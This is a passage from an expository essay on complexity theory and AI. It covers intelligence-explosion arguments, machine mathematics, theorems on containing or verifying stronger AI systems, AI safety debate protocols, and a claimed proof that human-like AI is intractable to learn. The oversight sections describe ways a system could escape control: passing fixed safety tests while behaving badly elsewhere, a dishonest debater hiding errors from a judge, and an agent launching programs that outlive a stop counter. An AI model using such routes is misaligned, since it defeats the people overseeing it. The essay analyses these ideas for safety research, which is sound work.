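The best support for this argument is the familiar arithmetic of exponential growth. If planning a campaign with n moving parts takes 2ⁿ steps and a human organisation can manage 100 parts, an AI with a million times as much computing power could manage only about 120, against 10,000 if the planning took n³ steps. It doesn't matter whether the millionfold advantage comes from faster chips, tighter code or a million copies working in parallel, since each of them buys the same 20 parts. In chess, where a typical position allows about 35 moves, a program that examined every line of play would see less than four half-moves further ahead. (A half-move is one move by one player.)

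### Why being bound by the same limits leaves room for large differences

Most of Gwern's reply concerns the premise that an agent's tasks are NP-hard. Proofs of NP-hardness mostly concern exact answers on the worst inputs, and an agent can often use an approximate answer instead. For example, the traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

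An agent can also change the problem. A robot that navigates a warehouse less well than a person will manage if somebody paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture by von Neumann, who hoped to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Control is useful for systems that an agent can't predict without simulating them step by step. For example, a person who can't forecast exactly where a leaf will land in a storm can still pick it up and put it in a box.

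Gwern's reply to the idea that the best agent can be only slightly ahead is less successful. He points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. He adds that an AI needn't stay on the computers it starts with. These are good replies if difficulty grows polynomially, but they don't refute the idea if the growth is exponential.

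A better method can increase the size of the problems a program can solve far more than faster hardware can. Suppose two programs can each run for 10¹⁸ steps. On an input of size n, one has a heuristic that limits its search to 1.5ⁿ steps, and the other has one that limits it to 1.1ⁿ. The first can handle inputs up to size 102, and the second up to size 434. Both still take exponential time, so both are consistent with P ≠ NP.

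In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argued that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains just as much as computers, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem in polynomial time to defeat humanity, he wrote. They would only need to be smarter than us and have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. He added that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

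The premise that small improvements bring small rewards fails wherever agents compete. A runner can win the gold medal by a fraction of a second. A delivery company with a profit margin of only a few per cent gains a lot from shortening its routes by 1% or 2%. Looking a few half-moves further ahead also gives a chess program a large advantage. In experiments published in 1982, Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other, and a version that looked one half-move further ahead usually won.

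Small advantages also accumulate. Gwern compares Komodo, probably the strongest chess program in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings of 3358 and 2882 imply that Komodo would score about 94% against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. An advantage that compounds can matter even more. If two investors start with the same amount and one earns one percentage point a year more than the other, that investor will be about twice as rich after 70 years.

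Finally, AI systems are easy to copy. Gwern estimates that producing a world-class human Go player takes more than 15 years of training and a pool of millions of children to choose from, while copying a trained program only takes another computer. A participant in the 2011 thread had made the same point in a discussion of the novelist Greg Egan, whose fiction often assumes that all minds face the same computing bottlenecks. Even if Egan was right, the participant argued, AIs could think millions of times faster than people, multiply quickly and coordinate better.

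Gwern says, correctly, that any one of these objections destroys the argument, because the argument depends on all its premises. But refuting it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, or that returns to intelligence are large. Part of Gwern's evidence for large returns is that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and have had enormous effects on the planet, even if each additional neuron contributed less than the one before. This is suggestive, but elephants have three times as many neurons as people, so neuron count is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

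### What better heuristics cannot do

Walsh anticipated part of this reply. He granted that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI often uses heuristics to solve problems that are intractable in that case. But he wrote that there are also limits on how good heuristics can be, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find approximate answers to some classes of problems.

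If P ≠ NP, there are problems on which a superintelligence limited to polynomial time could guarantee hardly better results in the worst case than coin tossing gives on average. One involves satisfiability formulas in which every clause has three different variables. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths (87.5%) of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three tosses go the wrong way. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee satisfying even 88% of the clauses, even when some assignment satisfies all of them.

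Like the other results on NP-hardness, this one limits what an algorithm can guarantee on every input. Solvers do far better than 88% on most formulas that engineers write. Walsh's claim is therefore right about problems where failure on rare inputs matters, and it is strongest where an opponent chooses the inputs, as in cryptography.

But an attacker may not need to break a cipher. Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency got round encryption, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, including intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware, tapping the cables between data centres and building weaknesses into common software. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar argument about superintelligence. It could probably never break some ciphers, but they would offer little protection to someone whose computer it could physically take apart. Developing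 the technology to do so might itself require solving an intractable problem. As weak evidence that it wouldn't, the post points out that people have designed engines and processors without trying every possible design, although someone who didn't know the outcome might have predicted that they would have to.

Some limits on self-improvement don't depend on any conjecture. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because it has to distinguish all the possible orderings. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so an AI that rewrote its own sorting program could save at most about 2.5% of the comparisons. Programmers can already avoid this limit when the items are whole numbers, by putting them into bins according to their digits instead of comparing them. And nobody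 thinks that slow sorting is what holds AI back. No one has a similar bound for learning or scientific research, which a complexity argument against self-improvement would need.

### Hard problems that programs already solve

The premise that agents can handle only small NP-hard problems can be tested, since programs have worked on such problems for decades. In the largest travelling salesman problem that Gwern mentions as solved exactly, researchers found the shortest tour of 85,900 places and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, so even a computer the size of the universe could have tried only a negligible share of them.

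Satisfiability solvers handle even larger inputs. Gwern cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into formulas. The formula for one satellite-scheduling problem had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and Rintanen's program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without having to undo any choices.

That last detail shows how little a formula's difficulty depends on its size. A formula with 20 million variables is easy if almost every sensible choice leads to a solution. The pigeonhole formula described earlier has far fewer variables, yet the standard solvers of the same period could not solve it. Random formulas with three entries per clause and about 4.3 clauses per variable can be too hard at several hundred variables for a program that has to prove that no solution exists. The premise is therefore wrong about many formulas that people need to solve,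 although it holds for others that are easy to write down.

Go, when generalized to boards of any size, is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. DeepMind's program AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It didn't need to play perfectly, because people are far from perfect players. According to figures that Gwern cites, professionals choose the best move about half the time and lower their chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points with each move.

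Later research on Go also showed how a strong heuristic can fail. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into positions it misjudged, even though the same program lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. As the difference between average and worst cases would suggest, KataGo's superhuman play in typical games did not protect it from an opponent who deliberately exploited its weaknesses.

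Naam's own example was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and in simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, and by 2022 the company had published about 200 million predicted structures.

AlphaFold 2 learned what natural proteins tend to look like from known structures and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. It doesn't solve the NP-hard problem. Natural proteins are also unlikely to be hard cases, because cells need proteins that fold quickly and reliably, and evolution has eliminated most chains that get stuck in the wrong shape. Someone who encoded a difficult satisfiability formula as a chain of amino acids would have no reason to expect either AlphaFold or nature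 to fold it correctly. Naam was right that the exact calculation is intractable, but biologists mostly wanted the shapes and got them without that calculation.

### Mathematics by machine in 2025 and 2026

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the complexity argument to mathematics. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can push back the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines already played both better than people.

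Mathematics has since become a better test. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. The correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026).

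A high score on FrontierMath means that a system can find answers that specialists had already found. Solving the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand, is closer to research. Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from it. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions others had already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 more or less on their own, and mathematicians who searched the literature found no earlier solution. But many problems on the list had received little attention, so an open Erdős problem isn't necessarily hard.

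In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof leaves little doubt about the logic, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Readers also cannot work out from the number of manuscripts how many attempts failed.

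AI systems have also helped with complexity theory. In 2025 Aaronson and Freek Witteveen proved a limit on how far a standard kind of method can reduce errors in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Aaronson credited GPT-5 with the key idea for one step, which the model produced after several wrong suggestions. He thought he and Witteveen would have found the idea themselves within a week or two.

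The same year, three Google researchers, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta, used the company's AlphaEvolve system to strengthen a result on approximation. The problem is to divide the people in a network into four groups so that as many pairs of friends as possible are in different groups. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best possible number is NP-hard. The new proof lowered the figure to 98.7%, which means the problem is slightly harder than anyone had proved before. AlphaEvolve found a small network that serves as a building block in the proof.

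By contrast, the AI-produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also from October 2026, removed a supposed barrier to AI progress. In the LessWrong debate of 2011, the participant who raised P ≠ NP had also cited this hypothesis as a severe limit on how much software for tasks like the travelling salesman problem could improve. The refutations may remove that limit only for formulas far too large to matter in practice.

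### Why this is not evidence that P = NP

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but machines may still be able to find proofs, as people do. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and nobody took this as evidence that P = NP. A machine that finds hundreds of proofs is about equally likely whether or not P = NP, so its success isn't evidence either way.

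The method Gödel asked about would also show when a statement has no proof of a given length. When a current system fails to prove a statement, a short proof may still exist. Published successes don't show how the required computation grows, because they come from different problems selected after the fact.

Better evidence would come from inputs that theorists believe are hard, such as random formulas with 4.3 clauses per variable. If an AI produced a single program that correctly solved such formulas at ever larger sizes, with running time growing only as n³, theorists would have to reconsider their beliefs about average-case hardness. This would not prove P = NP, which also requires solving the worst-case formulas efficiently. Breaking RSA wouldn't prove it either, because factoring is probably not NP-complete.

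The new algorithm for 3-SAT is the closest to an exception, because it works on every formula, and it slightly lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP. But the algorithm would have been equally strong evidence if a graduate student had found it.

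## Whether people can check or predict a more capable system, 1985 to 2026

A mathematician can check a Lean proof without being able to find it or knowing anything about the system that wrote it. Most of what AI systems produce, such as plans, advice and large computer programs, comes without a proof. People who want to rely on it can try to check that the system will never do harm, or they can check its answers one at a time. Theorists have proved that no general method exists for checking systems in this way, but that a weak checker can verify a much stronger machine's answers to some very hard questions.

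### No program can recognise every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, imagined a guard that lets another program run only if it won't harm people. They argued that no such guard can exist:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could read any program and its input, and always tell correctly whether running it would harm people.
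2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I. If T runs forever, the harmful step never comes.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so Harm can't exist.

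For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To classify the new program, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists, which would settle Goldbach's conjecture that none does.

A human inspector could avoid the question by noticing the harmful last step and refusing to run the program. A guard program could do the same without contradicting the theorem. If it ran only programs it had proved harmless, it would never let a harmful one through, but it would also block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count a system as containable only if the guard also lets it act whenever it is harmless.

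The argument depends little on superintelligence, because replacing the harmful last step with one that prints the letter X shows that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever print an X. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and feel safe in practice, but see no obvious reason to extend that confidence to a superintelligence.

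Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objected that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, while containment may also depend on how the program computes it. For example, someone watching a program's memory could read a secret that the program wrote there and later erased. Fox concluded that the question of whether a program could recognise contained machines is still open, though he expected the answer to be no. He is right about Rice's theorem, but the four-step argument doesn't need it. If the new program keeps the secret away from T and writes it to memory only after T stops, the secret leaks exactly when T halts.

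Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results that limit what AI systems, or the people in charge of them, can do. They concluded that theorems like Turing's make 100% guarantees of security impossible. They were cautious about some of the other results, noting that one proof that AI is uncontrollable holds only "under degenerate conditions" and questioning how another defines "superhuman".

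### Building systems that people can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposed building AI systems from parts with proven properties, and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Engineers who need a guarantee can start with such parts instead of an arbitrary program.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this approach. They wrote that such methods work for tasks like train scheduling, but not for a superintelligence that is written in a general-purpose language and takes the state of the world as its input. But some programs in general-purpose languages can be verified. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with almost 9,000 lines of C, does what its specification says. The harder problem is that nobody has a specification of "harmless",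 or a comparable proof for a network with billions of weights.

Melo and colleagues most want to guarantee that the system stops. A neural network of fixed size always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a checker could try all 2ᴸ inputs, so every question about its outputs is decidable. But a message of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs, which is too many to try.

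They consider it more practical to check each output as it appears, using a second program that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. Chess websites do something similar when they reject illegal moves. Anyone who could predict every move of a program like Komodo could play as well as Komodo, yet even a beginner can be sure that its next move on such a site will be legal. So people can guarantee some facts about a stronger system's behaviour even when they can't predict it.

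The guarantee that the system stops can disappear when a program repeatedly feeds a language model's output back into the model, as AI agents do. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps, and giving the system a goal that loses value over time. The second idea works only if the system really pursues that goal, which a checker would want to know. Neither idea prevents harm before the system stops, and an agent with internet access could start another program that keeps running afterwards. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

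### Checking in a finite world

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through all their possible states. In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita concluded that checking whether a system is safe in one fixed finite environment is decidable but PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Gumbau Mezquita also concluded that checking whether it is safe in all finite environments, however large, is undecidable.

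The second result relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A program's whole run fits in a finite table, with one row for each step, if and only if the program halts. Anyone who could always tell whether a given event, such as halting, occurs in some finite world could therefore solve the halting problem.

He also showed that, for systems that rewrite their own code, no program can determine in every case whether a change will preserve safety.

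These results assume that the verdict has to cover every possible environment, but an operator needs it only for the environments the system will run in. Nobody can list those in advance for a system connected to the internet, but the operator can restrict them, for example by cutting the connection. The results also apply only to a checker that must be fast, never wrong and never undecided for every safety rule that can be written in a very expressive logic, so they don't cover a checker that may answer "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita also grants that not every rule is hard to check.

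The assumption of unlimited self-modification fits current systems poorly. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, and its developers can test a new version before releasing it. Agents that write and run their own programs come closer to meeting the assumption, but the theorem may not apply even to them if the operator allows only a short list of approved changes.

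He writes that if P differs from PSPACE, some safety rules have no checking method that takes less than exponential time. This doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. A method could take more than polynomial time but less than exponential time, as the best known factoring methods for ordinary computers do.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems can't help, because a supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations and one that is strong enough needs a supervisor of its own. His proof for the weak supervisor assumes that it sees the system's behaviour only on a limited set of inputs fixed in advance, so the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a fair warning about safety tests. But a supervisor can also read the code, which can make it possible to prove something about every input. A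 proof that merge sort works, for example, covers infinitely many lists. A supervisor can also choose its test inputs at random, or check a particular answer without certifying the system that gave it.

### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, described proofs that take the form of a conversation. Arthur, the checker, can toss coins but has only polynomial time. Merlin, the prover, has unlimited computing power, but Arthur doesn't trust him.

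Suppose Arthur has maps of two friendship networks, each with 100 people, and Merlin claims that they have different structures, so that no renaming of the people turns one into the other. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to match up the names, far too many to try. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for Merlin to convince him:

1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
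2. He renames its people at random and sends the result to Merlin.
3. Merlin says which network Arthur started with.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and Arthur accepts the claim only if Merlin is right every time.

If the networks differ, Merlin can always recognise the one Arthur chose. If they have the same structure, the renamed copy contains no information about the coin, so Merlin has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly in each round, even with unlimited computing power. His chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Arthur can reduce this chance further by adding rounds, but the method fails if Merlin can see the coin.

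In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such conversations can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Merlin could convince Arthur who wins from any position in Hex, although Arthur could never explore all the possible games himself. The method turns the problem into a huge sum of values of a polynomial. Merlin makes a claim about the sum, and each round replaces it with a claim about a smaller sum, until Arthur can do the remaining calculation himself. Arthur usually catches a false claim, because two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If he tests one of a billion points at random, his chance of missing the difference is at most one in 100 million.

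Later variants protect the prover's secrets or save the checker's time. In the network example, an honest Arthur learns only that the networks differ, because Merlin tells him only how his own coins fell. Such proofs are called zero-knowledge proofs. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, anyone with an ordinary proof of a theorem can convince others that the proof exists while revealing almost nothing else about it. Probabilistically checkable proofs use a format in which errors show up almost everywhere. A program can convert any standard formal proof into this format, and a checker then needs to read only 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits to be confident that the proof is valid.

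### Debate between AI systems

Shamir's theorem is about mathematical problems and a checker that follows a program. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) adapted the idea to human judges by replacing Merlin with two rival AI systems. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system only for winning.

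"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing before a judge about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place might include thousands of points and replies, but the judge follows a single line of argument. If both debaters play well, neither can gain by choosing a weak line, so the line the judge sees is evidence about all the others.

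Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and a judge limited to polynomial time, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The correct figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks her to split that half again. After about ten rounds she is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. A dispute over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about a hundred rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ numbers to test.

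In "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei called their complexity results "analogies only", since they didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

### What later theorems require of the debaters

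In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the correct count for every range. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater with the same abilities as its opponent could exploit this. If Alice is dishonest, she can break a question into many smaller ones that neither debater can answer. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), both may know that there is a mistake somewhere, but Bob can't refute her because he can't find it.

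*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave rules under which an honest debater could win with a limited amount of computing, but the debaters had to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A 2025 paper removed this requirement for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of the smaller claims. Its guarantee held on average over many questions, and one debater's best strategy could depend on the other's in complicated ways.

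*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to every individual question. In its example from social science, the judge will accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. When Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding one she is wrong about. Ten independent attempts would expose her about 95% of the time.

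If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one false paper could overturn the result, and Bob's chance might be only 2%. The rules therefore let Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

A debate about a paper may lead to debates about smaller claims. With four levels and a one-in-four chance of success at each, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1 in 256. About 1,200 debates would catch it 99% of the time, even though the full argument could have 96 million claims at the lowest level. Bob doesn't have to know which claims are false, but an honest Alice must answer all her own sub-questions correctly and find an argument that isn't too sensitive.

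Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if their only access to human judgement is through verdicts. Shamir's method avoids such limits because it works directly on the formula that defines the problem, but nobody can write down a formula for human judgement.

The judge's time may be a smaller obstacle. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge who knows where to look needs to read only on the order of log n bits of the debate for any problem that debate can settle. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the emphasis on PSPACE and argues that theories of oversight should centre on learning, because even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. This correction seems sensible, since a system that has learned to read X-rays from a million images may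 have no chain of smaller claims for a judge to check.

### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. Without a debate, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When two agents took turns choosing the pixels to support different answers, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about a pixel's value.

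In 2024 a team led by Akbir Khan had language models debate questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could back up their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. A larger study the same year, led by Zachary Kenton, also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

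According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2024 evidence shows that weak models can supervise strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability is too large. Li and colleagues describe the experiments of 2023 and 2024 as "some evidence" that debate helps certain limited judges. The researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because they knew the right answers in advance, but often nobody would know the right answers when checking a system far more capable than people.

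### Questions without a precise statement

The theorems about debate and about harmful programs all assume a question with a definite answer. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that "harm" has a precise meaning, but Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it includes insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge.

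In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the human verdict on the smallest questions counts as the truth. If people misjudge those questions, even a perfect debate will lead to wrong conclusions. The rule that combines the answers may also be wrong. For example, a debate can establish that most published papers support a claim, but if those papers all rely on the same faulty survey, the claim may still be false.

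*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when the facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are far more persuasive than they are. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can mislead a judge with truthful evidence by choosing how to present it, so the judge may accept a correct claim but still reach the interpretation the debater wanted.

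A city council might ask two AI systems to debate whether to build a bypass. The debate could expose an arithmetic mistake in the traffic forecast or a misquoted study of air pollution. But if the debaters agree on all the facts and still disagree about how many minutes of saved travel time justify the noise in someone's garden, the judge has no smaller factual question left to check.

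## The claim that human-like AI cannot be learned in feasible time, 2008 to 2026

In 2024 a group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, published what it called a proof that machine learning can't produce human-like cognition in feasible time. The proof grew out of a test that van Rooij had long applied to theories of how people think.

### Theories that would take the brain too long

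Van Rooij (2008) argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* that human mental capacities must be tractable, meaning that a brain can exercise them in a feasible amount of time, because brains have limited resources for computation. For example, a psychologist might propose that understanding a sentence consists of solving a certain problem. If solving it for a sentence of ordinary length would take millions of years, the proposal must be wrong, however well it fits experiments with very short sentences.

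Theories of analogy illustrate the test. Schoolchildren learn that an atom is like the solar system, with electrons in place of planets and the nucleus in place of the Sun. According to structure-mapping theory, people find such analogies by pairing the objects in one situation with those in the other in a way that preserves as much of the system of relations ("attracts", "revolves around") as possible. Finding the best pairing is NP-hard in general. With 20 objects on each side, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ complete pairings, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 77 years to try them all.

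A theorist can reject an intractable theory or repair it, usually by restricting the inputs. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues used structure mapping to illustrate the search for a repair in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*. If each situation contains only five objects, there are 120 complete pairings, and checking which relations each one preserves is quick, even with thousands of relations. The repaired theory would be that people reliably find the best analogy only when there are few objects, and an experimenter could test that by adding objects.

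Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if the running time may grow very quickly with one feature of the input but grows only polynomially with everything else. Van Rooij argued that cognitive scientists should adopt this standard, because insisting on polynomial time for all inputs might exclude true theories. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which the strict standard fails and the looser one works. It also describes a case from social reasoning in which the tasks people find difficult aren't the ones that are difficult according to complexity theory.

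Some researchers think this problem isn't real, because people don't perform the calculations in a theory and only behave as if they did. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examined this reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*. The reply doesn't remove the problem if behaviour matches the theory on every input, because whatever people do instead must then solve the same hard problem. If behaviour matches only on some inputs, the theory must be restricted, as the theory of analogy was.

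### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, applied the same tools to the task of building AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and who can use any learning method, present or future. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do. The only question is whether Ingenia can find one in feasible time.

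The formal version of this task is called AI-by-Learning:

- A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. In each situation, a certain fraction of the possible behaviours are human-like.
- Ingenia can draw random examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and is given a number K, the maximum length of the program.
- The task is to find a program within that length that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.
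- Ingenia's method may usually fail, as long as it succeeds with some small probability.

"Slightly" and "small" here mean that neither quantity may shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if a quarter of all behaviours are human-like and n is 100, a margin of 1/n means that a program only has to be right 26% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose such an easy task. They argue that if even this task is intractable, real engineers with messy data and higher ambitions must face a harder one.

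### The proof, step by step

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a way of drawing random n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The problem guarantees that either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. The question had been open for three decades, partly because Ker-I Ko had shown that no relativizing proof, meaning one that would still work with every oracle, could settle it. Hirahara's proof does not relativize.

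Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction, much as in the sealed-box argument about pseudorandom functions:

1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
3. Run M on examples from this distribution. It produces a program, which may or may not be any good.
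4. Test the program on fresh examples. If the margin to be detected is one percentage point, a million examples are plenty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds only 1% of the time, 500 runs will include a success with a probability above 99%.
6. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect short program exists, M will almost certainly find a program that beats guessing in one of its runs. If none exists, no run can find a program that beats guessing. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so AI-by-Learning is at least as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. It implies that AI-by-Learning is intractable if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

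### From the theorem to a forecast

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind, such as language or perception. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like because people test them too gently, and they say better ones will still fail to match human behaviour even approximately. They argue that building a mind piece by piece can't work either, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

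They don't deny that a machine could think in principle, and they want psychologists to keep using computational ideas to state and test theories. They object to "makeism", the belief that one can build cognition and thereby explain it. Van Rooij was blunter in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, which reported her view that human-level AI is "impossible" and that there will never be enough computing power to create it by machine learning.

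Even if every step of the theorem's proof is right, no claim about decades follows from it, because a hardness result alone doesn't determine how large n must be before a task becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues say that trivially simple situations may be manageable and that situations of human complexity are not, but the theorem doesn't establish where the boundary lies.

They also make a more modest argument against companies that call human-level AI inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed must have a feasible procedure that provably finds the thing. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who literally says "inevitable", but the argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks, based on the evidence, that success is likely. A search can succeed without a guarantee, as Helsgaun's program did when it found the shortest tour of Sweden.

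### Two meanings of D

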